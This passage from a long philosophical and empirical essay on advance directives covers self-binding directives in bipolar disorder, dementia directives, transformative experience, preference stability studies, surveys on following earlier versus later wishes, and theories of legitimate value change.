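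Gergel and Owen take a version of this view. They think a person's normal self depends on values and beliefs that stay recognisable over time, and that mania can interrupt this continuity. They also object to comparing mania with weakness of will. The academic at the party feels two desires at once and might talk himself out of flirting, but P, when manic, feels no conflict and has no doubts that anyone could appeal to.

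The well self may not want treatment. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) quotes a person who enjoys being manic and finds those periods "happy, productive". If someone holds this opinion when well, doctors can't override it in the name of the well self. The appeal to authenticity supports people who choose to bind themselves, but it doesn't give doctors general permission to treat mania early.

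*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes that an earlier decision has authority only if it expresses values the person still holds, and does so better than their present wishes do. This test does not require anyone to identify a real self. If P gave away his furniture during an episode but still cared about having a home, his directive would serve that value better than his refusal does. But the Russian no longer holds the ideals behind his document, so he would be free to keep his land.

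This seems better to me than describing a contest between a real self and a false one. But if mania temporarily removed a value altogether, the directive would lose its authority just when P most needed it. A defender could answer, as Vogelstein did about delirium, that people keep many of their desires even when they cannot feel them. Somebody would still have to work out which of P's values had survived while he insisted that they had not.

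### The right to change one's mind

John Stuart Mill argued that the state should not enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Critics of self-binding have borrowed this argument. In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Aditi Bagchi criticises more generally the idea that promises and contracts enhance autonomy. Bagchi argues that people constantly revise their values and plans, and that binding commitments favour the older ones over the newer ones. Bagchi regards this fickleness as a valuable moral feature of people, although it conflicts with other things that matter.

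A self-binding directive differs from slavery if the person can cancel it when well. Standing and Lawlor illustrate this with two ways Jack might reject his contract. In the first, he makes an appointment with his psychiatrist and explains that he no longer wants it. In the second, his friend reports that he has stopped taking his medication, and he first objects to the contract when a doctor arrives with the drugs. Standing and Lawlor would accept the first change of mind but be suspicious of the second. They also adopt Spellecy's suggestion that a real change of mind involves rationally reconsidering one's plan, which is harder to change than a passing desire. On this account, doctors would look at how Jack reached his decision without judging whether it was a good one.

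It's a sensible test, but it favours organised people. One respondent to the bipolar survey worried about having changed their mind and "not updated the original plan". Someone might stop believing in their directive in March, mean to cancel it, and become ill in April before doing so. Their objection would then look exactly like Jack's. Regular renewal would help, since a directive that expired after a year could not bind anyone who had abandoned it long before.

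### Pressure, force and mistaken triggers

Some warning signs are hard to distinguish from ordinary life. Gergel and Owen cite a Dutch directive that allowed six weeks of compulsory treatment if a woman with bipolar disorder showed any two of eight signs. These included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, neglecting herself and a "basic rejecting attitude". A person who is well could show two of these signs by being generous while in a bad mood. Gergel and Owen object that the Dutch system, as they understood it, relied on the signs without requiring anyone to confirm that she had lost capacity. P's signs are also hard to distinguish from ordinary life, because he might take up religion or philosophy while well.

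Clinicians could also misuse their influence when a patient writes the directive. The patient knows that the psychiatrist can already have them detained, so it is hard to be sure that they agree to anything freely. Some respondents feared their relatives more, and one described a "very controlling" family. Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* (2023) reports a recommendation that a neutral party be present. But Gergel and Owen want the clinician to remain closely involved, because a directive written without one may request unsuitable treatment.

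Enforcing even a well-drafted directive may lead to a frightening struggle. Supporters hope that earlier treatment will mean less force overall, and a patient may give in more readily on seeing a request in their own words. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet. Standing and Lawlor suggest that people should be able to state how much restraint they would accept, and that their directive should lapse if treatment would require more. Someone might rather risk an episode than have four people hold them down.

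### What the literature and patients say

Stephenson and colleagues reviewed the reasons academics have given for and against self-binding directives. They searched nine databases up to March 2022, screened 2,542 records and added some articles from other sources, ending up with 50. They sorted the reasons into themes and counted how many articles mentioned each.

| Reasons in favour | Articles (of 50) | Reasons against | Articles (of 50) |
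|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes autonomy | 38 | Diminishes autonomy | 26 |
| Promotes wellbeing, reduces harm | 24 | Too hard to implement | 21 |
| Improves relationships | 15 | Capacity is hard to assess | 18 |
| Makes coercion justifiable | 14 | Problems about personal identity | 18 |
| Patients or psychiatrists support it | 6 | Legislation is difficult | 17 |
| Reduces coercion | 5 | Causes harm | 3 |

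Stephenson and colleagues counted every reason an article mentioned, even if its author rejected it. The totals therefore show what academics discuss, but are little help in judging which arguments are good. Only seven of the articles used empirical evidence to support their conclusions.

Autonomy is the leading argument on both sides, and Stephenson and colleagues suggest this is because people mean different things by it. Enforcing a directive restricts someone's freedom to do what they want now but may serve their long-term plans. They also think that several objections, including the comparison with slavery, apply only to capacity-insensitive directives, which can be enforced even while the person has decision-making capacity. This explanation is helpful, but it doesn't settle which kind of autonomy a doctor should protect when a patient with capacity wants to leave.

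Gergel and colleagues analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to 20,134 people on its mailing list in late 2017. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder whose answers they used, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 10% did not and 13% were undecided. Among the 565 who gave clear reasons, 463 (82%) were in favour, and 411 of these said that illness distorted their thinking or decisions. One supporter wrote, "It gives back the power to me", while an opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human".

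Many of these people had relevant experience. Among those who gave reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had experienced compulsory detention. But only 5.6% of those contacted, including carers, completed a questionnaire, and people interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to reply. The question also opened with the statement that "some people think" self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement.

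More importantly, the question was whether others should respect a person's care plan even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. It did not mention forced treatment or whether the person still had capacity. Since most supporters talked about distorted thinking, many were probably imagining someone who had lost capacity. Their answers support Gergel and Owen's proposal much better than they support binding a capable person.

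### Where the law permits it

Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy*, compared eleven jurisdictions and named the Netherlands and Washington State as places where people can bind themselves in advance to treatment. Washington has allowed this since 2003. Stephenson and colleagues mention that several other American states have elements of self-binding in their laws, such as a rule that people can't revoke a directive while they lack capacity.

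The Netherlands introduced self-binding directives in 2008 and now regulates them under a law that took effect in 2020. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) describes the rules. Someone must assess the person's capacity when they write the directive. The directive has to specify what care they want, when it should begin and how long it should last, as well as how long the document remains valid and whom to contact. A second, independent psychiatrist must review the case before a judge can authorise compulsory treatment. To revoke the directive, the person has to meet the same conditions as when they made it. This protects the directive from impulsive cancellation but makes it harder for a capable person to change their mind.

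In Germany, people can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, and doctors must respect a valid refusal even if a court has committed the patient to hospital. But *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that German law has no explicit provision for self-binding, so an advance request to be treated despite later objections has weaker legal force than an advance refusal.

There is very little evidence about how often people use self-binding directives. In 2015, Gergel and Owen reported that take-up in the Netherlands was extremely small and might be falling, which they blamed on complicated procedures. Nobody seems to have published a count for 2025 or 2026. The Dutch government's *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, an explanatory memorandum on a proposed reform, says practitioners still find the procedures for compulsory care too long and complex. The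 reform would change the tools that help patients keep some control over their care, including self-binding directives. Public consultation began on 21 March 2025, according to the Dutch mental health organisation MIND (2025).

England reformed its Mental Health Act in 2025 and chose a milder approach, offering people *advance choice documents* that record their wishes about treatment. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a London hospital trust introduced them ahead of the reform, with trained staff to help patients write them. It cites reviews which found that such documents can reduce detentions by up to 25%. This is encouraging, but it is not evidence that self-binding works, because P wants doctors to detain him *sooner*. A study that counted detentions might record his directive as a failure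 even if it saved his home.

### When the case for binding is strongest

P's case is persuasive because so many things favour early treatment at once. Someone who lacked one or two of them might still have a good claim to help, but the case for overriding their objection would be weaker. It is strongest when:

- **They know what they are choosing.** They have been through the illness and the treatment before, and have seen what happens without it.
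- **They chose freely.** They had capacity when they wrote the directive, and neither their family nor their doctors pressed them into it.
- **They foresaw the objection.** They said what others should do if they refused.
- **Something has impaired their judgment.** An independent assessor finds that they have lost capacity, and their objection doesn't come from new information or careful thought.
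- **Waiting would do serious harm.** The harm threatens something they still care about, and the warning signs have predicted it reliably in the past.
- **The restraint is brief and limited.** It lasts no longer than necessary and uses only the treatment and force they agreed to.
- **They will be able to judge it afterwards.** They can expect to recover, review what happened and change the arrangement.
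- **They could easily have cancelled it.** They had a simple way to withdraw while they were well, and they renewed the directive recently.

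## Can people foresee what they will later want, and whose wishes do others follow?

P has been in hospital about twenty times, so he knows what he is asking for when he requests early treatment. A healthy woman who writes instructions about dementia has never had it. She can watch relatives who have it, but L. A. Paul, in *Whose Preferences?*, argues that people can't imagine some experiences unless they have had them.

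### Experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand

People have to eat durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit, to learn what it tastes like and whether they enjoy it. They can't learn either from a description such as "It smells like dead rats", which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats. Philosophers call a discovery like this an *epistemic transformation*. An experience can also change what someone cares about most, which is a *personal transformation*. A transformative experience does both. Paul's examples are fighting in a war, having a first child, gaining sight after a life of blindness and converting to a religion.

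It is hard to plan for a transformative experience because a person can't picture the outcome beforehand, and the experience will also change the preferences she would use to judge it. A woman choosing between two jobs, by contrast, can usually picture each and ask which she would prefer.

Walsh (2020), in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, applied this idea to dementia. Walsh describes a real patient, Mrs Black, who was diagnosed with mid-stage dementia at 85. She had trouble recalling her relatives' names and faces, but the nurses at her care home found her exceptionally happy. Then she developed a serious bacterial infection. In an advance directive made while she had capacity, she had said she did not want life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognise her family and friends, and the directive was followed. Marcia Sokolowski,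 who had written about the case, questioned this outcome in The Canadian Jewish News, saying that "we place too much value on competence."

Walsh argues that dementia is a transformative experience, that the preferences it produces are legitimate, and that doctors should give them moral weight. She adds that doctors already tend to do so, since they are very reluctant to carry out a directive that would harm a patient's well-being.

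Paul finds this plausible. She doesn't think anyone can resolve the conflict by discovering what Mrs Black really wanted. Mrs Black preferred one thing before the change and another afterwards, and as Paul describes the case, she has no further preference that ranks the two, so there is no "temporally neutral fact" about her wishes. Families often value a directive because it spares them from guessing what their relative would have wanted. Paul thinks they can't rely on it for this, and that they shouldn't blame themselves if they can't reconcile the earlier wishes with the later ones.

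Some people do rank the two, however, like the woman in Davis's argument who expected that she might be content with dementia. Paul could answer that she ranked a life she knew against one she couldn't imagine. So it matters how much people can learn about dementia before they have it.

### How ignorant are people?

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes two main kinds of reply. One is that people have often had similar experiences. For example, someone who brought up a much younger brother already knows something about being a parent. The other is that people can imagine more than Paul allows, perhaps by building on a smaller experience such as an evening's babysitting.

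These replies are more convincing for parenthood than for severe dementia. Forgetting a name or waking up confused is a little like dementia, but healthy people soon recover and think about it with their memory intact. We also have less testimony about severe dementia, because people who have it may be unable to describe their lives, as new parents often do. Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, suggests asking people who have recovered from one of the few reversible dementias. Their accounts could help, although they might remember little of that time, and their condition may not have been much like advanced Alzheimer's disease.

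Someone could also rely on probabilities. If most people with dementia in good care homes seemed content, a woman might conclude that she probably would be too. The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, questions this kind of inference. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't say that her own chance is a half. Someone planning for dementia likewise may not know which patients she will resemble. This uncertainty gives her a reason to be less confident in her directive, but leaving no directive wouldn't reduce it, and someone would still have to decide about her treatment.

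### Persad's reply to Walsh

Persad first points out that doctors could give Mrs Black's present wishes some weight and still give her directive more. Walsh therefore needs a further argument about how the two compare to show that her present wishes should prevail.

He also doubts that doctors' habits support her view. Many doctors fail to discuss costs with their patients, and some treat overweight patients worse than others, but nobody takes this as evidence that they should. Doctors' reluctance to follow directives might reflect good moral judgment, or only a preference for making the decisions themselves. Dworkin was writing about severe dementia, while Mrs Black was in the middle stage, when patients can often still say what they want. Persad therefore thinks that even Dworkin could accept some of these patients' requests, such as those for pain relief.

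Persad's main objection concerns Paul's own advice about transformative choices. Since people can't know what such an experience will be like, Paul thinks they should ask whether they want to discover it. Someone who doesn't value this kind of discovery has a good reason to avoid the experience. Agnes Callard thinks people can want some discoveries and not others. A woman may want to find out what motherhood is like but not what emigration is like. On either view, Persad argues, a person can reasonably not want to discover what life with dementia is like. But unlike someone who decides against having children, she can't carry on with her old life. Her only way to avoid dementia may be to die before it develops, and she has less reason to do that if she trusts that her directive will be followed.

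Persad is right that ignorance alone doesn't transfer authority from the earlier self to the later one. A new mother has learned something and usually remembers her earlier life, so she can compare the two. Mrs Black may no longer be able to recall her earlier outlook. If the earlier self can't decide because she doesn't know what dementia is like, it is hard to see why the later self should decide when she no longer knows what she used to care about. Walsh's conclusion might still be correct, because it was Mrs Black who would live or die. But that is a reason to protect her present interests, as Dresser proposed, and it would apply even if dementia were easy to imagine.

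### How often do treatment preferences change?

Researchers can ask patients with other serious illnesses what they want on several occasions and check whether their answers last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research of this kind because policies that promote directives assume that people's choices are stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reports that earlier reviews supported this assumption but relied on studies that had asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

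Murali and colleagues reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 seriously ill patients, most of whom had cancer, heart failure or kidney failure. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. The best predictor of change was how often researchers asked. Among the 15 studies of good quality, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

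These figures depend partly on how instability was defined. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if they gave a different answer even once, so each extra round of questions gave patients another chance to qualify. Someone who wavered and then returned to their original view counts as having changed, and so does someone who misread the form. The figures therefore don't show that half of these patients would have rejected their own directives. Longer studies also didn't find detectably more change, as they should have if most patients had been moving steadily away from their first answers. The pattern looks more like fluctuation, although 15 studies are too few to be sure.

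Patients often changed their preferences in response to things that could later change them back. Those who felt hopeless were more likely to shift their priority from living longer towards living better, and in one study those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. Murali and colleagues also mention researchers who asked terminally ill people every twelve hours about their will to live and found that it rose and fell with their health and mood. Talking to patients about their future care did not clearly make their preferences more stable.

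Some preferences are more stable than others. For *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked frail older people how important six things were to them, and repeated the questions 12 and 24 weeks later. At least 80% gave stable answers about five of them, including comfort and independence, but only 61% did about extending life. This is a problem for directives, which are usually meant to settle whether to extend life.

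*National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, by Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, compared the answers older Americans gave in 2012 and 2018. National figures can be more reassuring, but they can stay steady while many individuals change their minds, since people who come to want treatment may balance those who stop wanting it.

None of this research follows people from health into severe dementia, and most of the patients could still change a form that no longer suited them. But the findings are a good reason to ask people several times before relying on what they wrote. If a woman has given the same answer for ten years, in good moods and bad, her directive is much better evidence of her values than a form she filled in the week after her diagnosis.

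### Two films about the same woman

People tend to assume that they will want later what they want now, even if their health or mood changes. Psychologists call this *projection bias*. People also tend to expect illness and disability to be worse than patients report. In *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, Volhard, Jessen and colleagues (2018) note that people with acquired disabilities commonly adapt to them and change their preferences. Healthy people may forget to allow for this.

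However, only part of the gap between patients and everyone else comes from bad predictions. A man who uses a wheelchair may rate his life as eight out of ten because he now compares himself with other people in wheelchairs. His rating would show that he had predicted badly only if he gave it because he enjoys his life more than he expected.

Volhard and colleagues tested how easily people's picture of dementia affects what they would accept. They recruited 278 healthy women aged 19 to 89 in and around Bonn, and asked some to imagine having advanced dementia and others to imagine being physically frail with a sound mind. All of them then considered the same five treatments:

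- antibiotics for pneumonia
- surgery for an aneurysm that was likely to burst
- a feeding tube for someone who could not swallow
- chemotherapy that might give them another year
- artificial nutrition during a coma after a stroke

Each woman rated how likely she was to want each treatment, from 0 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly). Those who imagined dementia gave lower ratings overall, and the difference was clear for antibiotics and the feeding tube.

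The 185 women in the dementia group then each watched one of two six-and-a-half-minute films, which Volhard and colleagues had cut from the same documentary about an elderly woman. One showed her failing at everyday tasks while her family talked about what she had lost. The other showed her doing things she could still manage. The women who saw the more positive film were then more willing to accept treatment, by a little under half a standard deviation on average. The effect was clear only for surgery and for antibiotics, which Margo would need. Both treatments could restore the patient's physical health.

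The experiment can't separate the effect of the encouraging film from that of the bleak one, because everyone in the dementia group watched a film. It therefore doesn't quite show that the encouraging film corrected a prejudice, although Volhard and colleagues largely take that view. Both films also showed true things about the same woman. In an earlier trial by Angelo Volandes and others, people watched a woman with dementia who could not communicate, walk or feed herself, and afterwards more of them preferred care that aimed only at comfort. A doctor could steer patients in either direction, without telling them anything false, by showing them only one kind of film.

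The Bonn experiment has other limits. All the participants were women, none of them signed a real directive, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the following week. They also remembered their first answers, which may have made them reluctant to change. Still, if a few minutes of film can make this much difference, anyone helping someone write a directive should show them good days as well as bad ones and let them revisit it.

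### How strictly do people want to be held to a directive?

Someone who doubts her own foresight can let other people depart from her instructions. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked patients how much leeway they would give a surrogate to override their directives.

| Leeway for the surrogate | Share of patients |
|---|---|
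| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

Most patients chose one of the extremes, so any single rule would go against what many of them wanted. If doctors always enforced directives, they would deny surrogates the full discretion that 31% of patients had given them. If they overrode a directive whenever the patient seemed content, they would ignore the 39% who had allowed no exceptions. A directive form could ask patients how much leeway they want to allow. Trust also matters. One patient in a later study thought leeway was fine for someone who had your best interests at heart, but pointed out that even a relative might not have them at heart.

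A surrogate whose relative gave them complete leeway, or never mentioned leeway, still has to decide what to do. Experimenters have tried to find out what ordinary people would choose in the surrogate's place, and why.

### Becoming a different person, for better or worse

Much of this research began with questions about identity. *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which people read about someone who had lost or changed a trait and judged whether that person was still the same person. Changes in moral character mattered more than loss of memory, a pattern researchers call the *moral self effect*. It also appears in real families. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often alters moral behaviour, were more likely than relatives of patients with Alzheimer's disease to see the patient as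 a different person.

People's judgments also depend on whether the person changed for better or worse. Kevin Tobia asked people about a man who had joined a research study and then had an accident that changed his character. They tended to think he could still have his data destroyed if he had become a better man, but had lost that right if he had become a worse one. Vilius Dranseika and others later put the case to both lawyers and lay people, and found that lawyers were more likely to protect his right whichever way he had changed. The lay answer is hard to defend, since unpleasant people have the same right to withdraw from research as anyone else.

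In *Personal Transformation and Advance Directives*, Earp, Latham and Tobia (2020) studied how people judge an advance directive's validity after a disease such as Alzheimer's has damaged the patient's brain.

The results of such experiments may depend on whether the directive requests or refuses treatment. A participant who thinks doctors should always cure a curable illness would follow a request for treatment and override a refusal. If researchers showed him only refusals, he would seem to favor the later self, even though he had no view about which self should prevail.

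Earp and colleagues also describe an experiment about a woman with late-stage dementia who was happy and had an easily curable illness, but had earlier signed a directive refusing treatment. Participants said whether she was still her *true self*, meaning who she really was, deep down. Almost all of those who thought she was still herself wanted to treat her. This would surprise philosophers who hold that a directive has authority because the patient is the same person who signed it. These participants apparently reasoned that if she was still herself, she could still change her mind.

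### Deciding for oneself, a friend or a stranger

All these participants were deciding for somebody else. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues examined whether people would give the same answer about themselves. They used responses from 1,445 Americans aged 51 or younger, who were randomly assigned to think about themselves, their best friend or a stranger called Robin.

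Participants first read about someone who might one day lose much of their mental ability and then develop a second illness. The illness would be fatal without treatment, which would be uncomfortable but would probably work. Those thinking about themselves or a friend chose a preference for or against treatment, and Robin's preference was assigned at random. Everyone then watched a 30-second time-lapse film of nature, to suggest years passing. In the second part, the person was in their seventies, had Alzheimer's disease and usually did not recognise their family. They had developed the second illness and now wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before. Participants then decided what should happen.

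Most people followed the later wish, 72% when it was for treatment and 60% when it was against. They were less willing to follow the later wish in their own case, as the table shows.

| Who the patient is | Follow a later wish for treatment | Follow a later wish against treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Oneself | 59% | 54% |

When the earlier wish was to refuse treatment, 78% of participants would still treat a stranger, while 59% would treat themselves. Their answers were almost the same for a friend as for a stranger. Toomey and colleagues think people choose differently for themselves because they know their own reasons for a preference much better than anyone else's, even a close friend's. A surrogate may therefore underestimate how often a relative would have wanted their earlier decision to stand.

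Part of the gap might exist because the people who imagined refusing treatment for themselves had chosen that preference, whereas Robin's was assigned at random. The group deciding for Robin therefore included many people who would have wanted treatment in Robin's place, and they may have been more willing to provide it. But participants also chose the friend's preference, and their answers about friends were nearly identical to those about Robin, so the random assignment is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

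Vogelstein suspected that many people defend precedent autonomy because they want their own directives followed, and the 19-point gap gives his suspicion some support. But even when people were deciding about themselves, more than half would follow the later wish, so plenty of people don't want their earlier directives followed.

### What the "true self" answers predicted

Toomey and colleagues also asked participants to rate, on a six-point scale, whether the person with Alzheimer's disease was still their true self deep down, and not just the same person in a superficial sense. Participants were more likely to say yes about other people than about themselves. When the earlier wish had been to refuse treatment, for example, 75% thought the stranger was still their true self, but only 51% thought this of themselves.

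These answers partly predicted what people would do. If the patient had once refused treatment and now wanted it, participants who saw the true self as intact were more likely to provide it, whoever the patient was. If the patient had once wanted treatment and now refused it, those participants were more likely to withhold it from a stranger, but there was no clear difference for a friend or oneself.

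Participants may have been more likely to see Robin's true self when they liked how Robin had turned out, or when they had already decided to save Robin. Robin had lost the same abilities in every version of the story, yet 75% saw the true self in the happy Robin who wanted treatment and only 59% saw it in the unhappy Robin who refused it. We therefore can't conclude that people first decide whether the true self has survived and then decide whose wishes to follow.

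The main result has a similar problem. To make the story believable, Toomey and colleagues described patients who wanted treatment as generally happy and those who refused it as generally depressed. In both versions, following the later wish therefore also served the patient's present welfare. Someone who agreed with Dresser and gave no authority to a wish expressed without capacity could have chosen the same answer as someone who thought people with dementia keep the right to change their minds. To separate these two views, researchers would need to describe a patient who was happy but refused treatment, or one who was miserable but asked for it.

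### What can survey answers settle?

Surveys like these can show how people judge and whether they do so consistently. A surrogate who learns that she would treat her mother against her mother's directive, but would want her own directive followed, needs to explain why. She may have a good reason, such as knowing why she wrote her own directive but having only a vague idea of why her mother wrote one. If she can't think of any relevant difference, though, she should trust at least one of her judgments less.

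Earp and colleagues go somewhat further. They think that if the people affected by an issue consistently judge it the same way, their agreement counts a little in favour of that judgment, and anyone who gives it no weight should say why. A critic might then show that the judgment depends on something irrelevant, such as a sexist attitude, or that other moral considerations outweigh it. They accept that ethics is not a "popularity contest" and don't claim that a majority verdict is ever decisive.

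This is a reasonable use of the evidence if the judgments are consistent, but they may not be. Volhard and colleagues cite a German survey about patients with dementia who seem content, in which only about a quarter of carers and health professionals would disregard an advance refusal of treatment. By contrast, 78% of Americans would treat Robin. The Germans may have been thinking of a signed document, whereas Robin had only mentioned a preference in conversation. The Germans may also have known more about dementia or the law. A survey could test these explanations, but it couldn't show which group was right about what a contented patient is owed.

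The participants in Toomey's experiment were healthy adults imagining old age, including both the 59% who would have themselves treated and the 41% who would not. They were making the kind of prediction that Paul distrusts, after watching half a minute of time-lapse film rather than living through several decades. But they had considered a conflict that most directives never mention, so their answers come close to what Davis called a most-inclusive preference. They disagreed even though all of them had first preferred to refuse treatment, so a surrogate who knows only that a relative refused treatment can't tell which group the relative would have joined.

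## Which changes of mind deserve to be followed?

Toomey's participants had to choose between Robin's earlier and later wishes knowing almost nothing about why the wish had changed, except that Robin had Alzheimer's disease. People who keep some or all of their capacity can often say more about why they changed their minds. Suppose Parfit's Russian spends a year on the estates before he inherits them. He sees that peasants who received small plots nearby have gone hungry, and he decides to keep the land together and pay better wages. Or suppose he spends the year dining with rich friends in St Petersburg and decides that helping the peasants can wait. He has full capacity and wants to keep the land in both cases, but he has a much better reason to ask his wife to release him in the first.

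A *legitimate value change* is one that came about in a way that gives the new values a claim to be followed. A change caused by seeing hungry peasants looks like learning, and one caused by the dinners looks like corruption, but it is hard to say in general what separates the two kinds. Most of the tests philosophers have suggested come from other debates, such as what makes a person autonomous or how beliefs should change over time.

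### Choosing new values and losing old ones

An athlete who can no longer run after an accident may decide to stop valuing running and find other things to care about. A former runner with dementia may also seem to stop caring about running. Jongsma (2020), in *Losing Rather than Choosing*, argues that the two changes should not count alike, because the athlete chose new values and the person with dementia only lost old ones. She writes that such patients "do not *choose* what they forget" (quoted in *The problem of value change*), so others shouldn't treat the values they still express as their highest priorities. Den Hartogh drew much the same contrast between Saul's conversion and dementia.

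Anand Sergeant replies that people rarely choose their values. They get them from their parents, their schools and whoever they happen to meet, and others respect those values because the person affirms them. Sergeant's main example is Carl, a 60-year-old teacher. As a teenager, Carl looked after his grandmother, who had dementia and eventually stopped recognising him. After she died, he told his doctor not to prolong his life if he ever reached that point. Then a car crash damages his memory, and he forgets his grandmother's illness. When the doctor reminds him of his instructions, he says that recognising his family no longer seems relevant. Sergeant thinks the doctor should clearly follow Carl's new wishes, even though Carl did not choose to forget.

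The example refutes the claim that an unchosen change never counts. But the doctor has a simpler reason to follow Carl, because Carl still has capacity. He can hear what happened to Diana, think about it and go back to his old view if he wants to. Sergeant therefore adds a version without the crash, in which Carl forgets Diana because of Alzheimer's disease. He chats to other patients, listens to the birds and says that he has "learned to enjoy the experiences I have left". Sergeant thinks doctors should respect this change of mind too, provided Carl can still value things in Jaworska's sense.

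By then, however, Carl may be no more able than Mrs Black to recall his earlier outlook and compare it with his present one. The athlete can do this, and so can Carl after the crash, with his doctor's help. Jongsma could say that this difference is what matters. A more plausible test would therefore be whether someone can still consider the old value before setting it aside, regardless of whether they chose to lose it. Sergeant answers that understanding and control come in degrees, and that doctors take children's preferences seriously even though children can't make fully autonomous decisions. But even if Carl's present values have some weight, they needn't outweigh his earlier decision, as Persad pointed out in reply to Walsh.

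Choosing a change does not make it legitimate either. Suppose a father finds his love for his children exhausting and chooses to take a drug that he knows will end it. If he had earlier asked his sister to make sure he kept visiting them, she would have little reason to think the request had lapsed. The Russian, by contrast, did not choose to be moved by the hungry peasants, and people seldom choose what moves them when they learn something.

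### Standing behind a value

Sergeant's remark about affirming one's values resembles a theory of autonomy by the philosopher John Christman. As Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets it out, a person is autonomous with respect to one of her basic values if:

1. she is able to form effective intentions to act on it;
2. she has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other motives;
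3. she would not be alienated from it if she reflected on it at length, in a variety of conditions and in light of how she came to hold it;
4. nothing would distort that reflection.

A person is alienated from a value if they feel constrained by it and firmly want to reject it. Merely lacking enthusiasm for it is not enough. Christman did not want to require people to endorse their values wholeheartedly, because few could.

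The test works well when someone didn't know how they came to hold a value. Suppose a man despises a colleague and then discovers that a rival invented the stories behind his contempt. If he now wants to be rid of the contempt, others needn't treat it as his considered view.

Carter applies the theory to advance directives but accepts that Christman probably didn't intend this use. Christman requires a capacity to reflect without "constriction, pathology, or manipulation", and Margo can't reflect on her values. But Christman allows the reflection to be hypothetical, so Carter thinks a decision-maker can carry it out for Margo, using her behaviour and stated preferences as evidence of her settled outlook. Carter imagines her reflecting as someone who still has dementia, so she would be unlikely to reject her contentment.

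Some of what Margo wrote can still apply. Carter imagines that she also refused cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which often breaks ribs and seldom works on very frail patients. If she refused it only to shorten her life with dementia, her doctors might overrule her. If she also wanted to avoid a violent procedure that would probably fail, they should respect the refusal, because nothing suggests that she feels differently about that now. Carter therefore wants people to discuss their reasons when they plan ahead. That seems like good advice even if one rejects the theory behind it.

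Yet the approach gives the decision-maker a great deal of power. A review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar complaint about the original theory. If hypothetical reflection is enough, other people can in principle judge whether someone is autonomous, even if that person has never reflected. Carter answers that interfering with someone is compatible with their freedom if it tracks their own interpretation of their interests. But it is doubtful that Margo still has an interpretation of her interests beyond the one her decision-maker supplies.

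A thoroughly manipulated person might pass Christman's test. A woman's friends in a sect might keep her short of sleep for weeks until she accepts their teachings. She might then reflect on her faith, knowing exactly what they did, and feel grateful because she thinks they rescued her. Quante points out that Christman seems to exclude only deep alienation, which leaves someone unable to present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others, and a contented convert can do that. Christman could still say that something is distorting her reflection, which is probably true. But the convert would reply that her old life distorted it and the sect cleared her head, and the theory needs an independent way to show that she is wrong.

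Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, holds that authentic values must have a causal history free of coercion and manipulation, because a person's attitude to her own desires may be a product of indoctrination. On this view, the values of the woman in the sect are not authentic, however grateful she is. But it is difficult to define manipulation without also disqualifying an ordinary upbringing, in which parents praise, scold and sometimes frighten their children into most of their early values.

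A change for the better can also fail Christman's test. A woman whose family taught her never to contradict men may start speaking up at work, then feel ashamed of it and want to stop. She is alienated from the new habit, but only because she still sees it as her family would.

### Expecting to know better

People who are about to learn something can sometimes make use of that fact in advance. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a principle he calls *Reflection*, which he had first proposed in 1984:

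P(A | my later probability for A is r) = r

Here P is how likely you now think something is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the upright bar means "given that". If A is the claim that it will rain tomorrow, you should now think rain 80% likely, given that you will later think it 80% likely. If you don't know what you will later think, your present probability should be an average of the probabilities you might end up with, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you think you are equally likely to end up at 90% or at 50%, you should be at 70% today.

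Van Fraassen describes a weather forecaster who says on the evening news that there is a 50% chance of rain. Under his own procedures, his updated forecast in the morning will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. His evening forecast must be faulty, because it isn't his best estimate of what he will say once he knows more.

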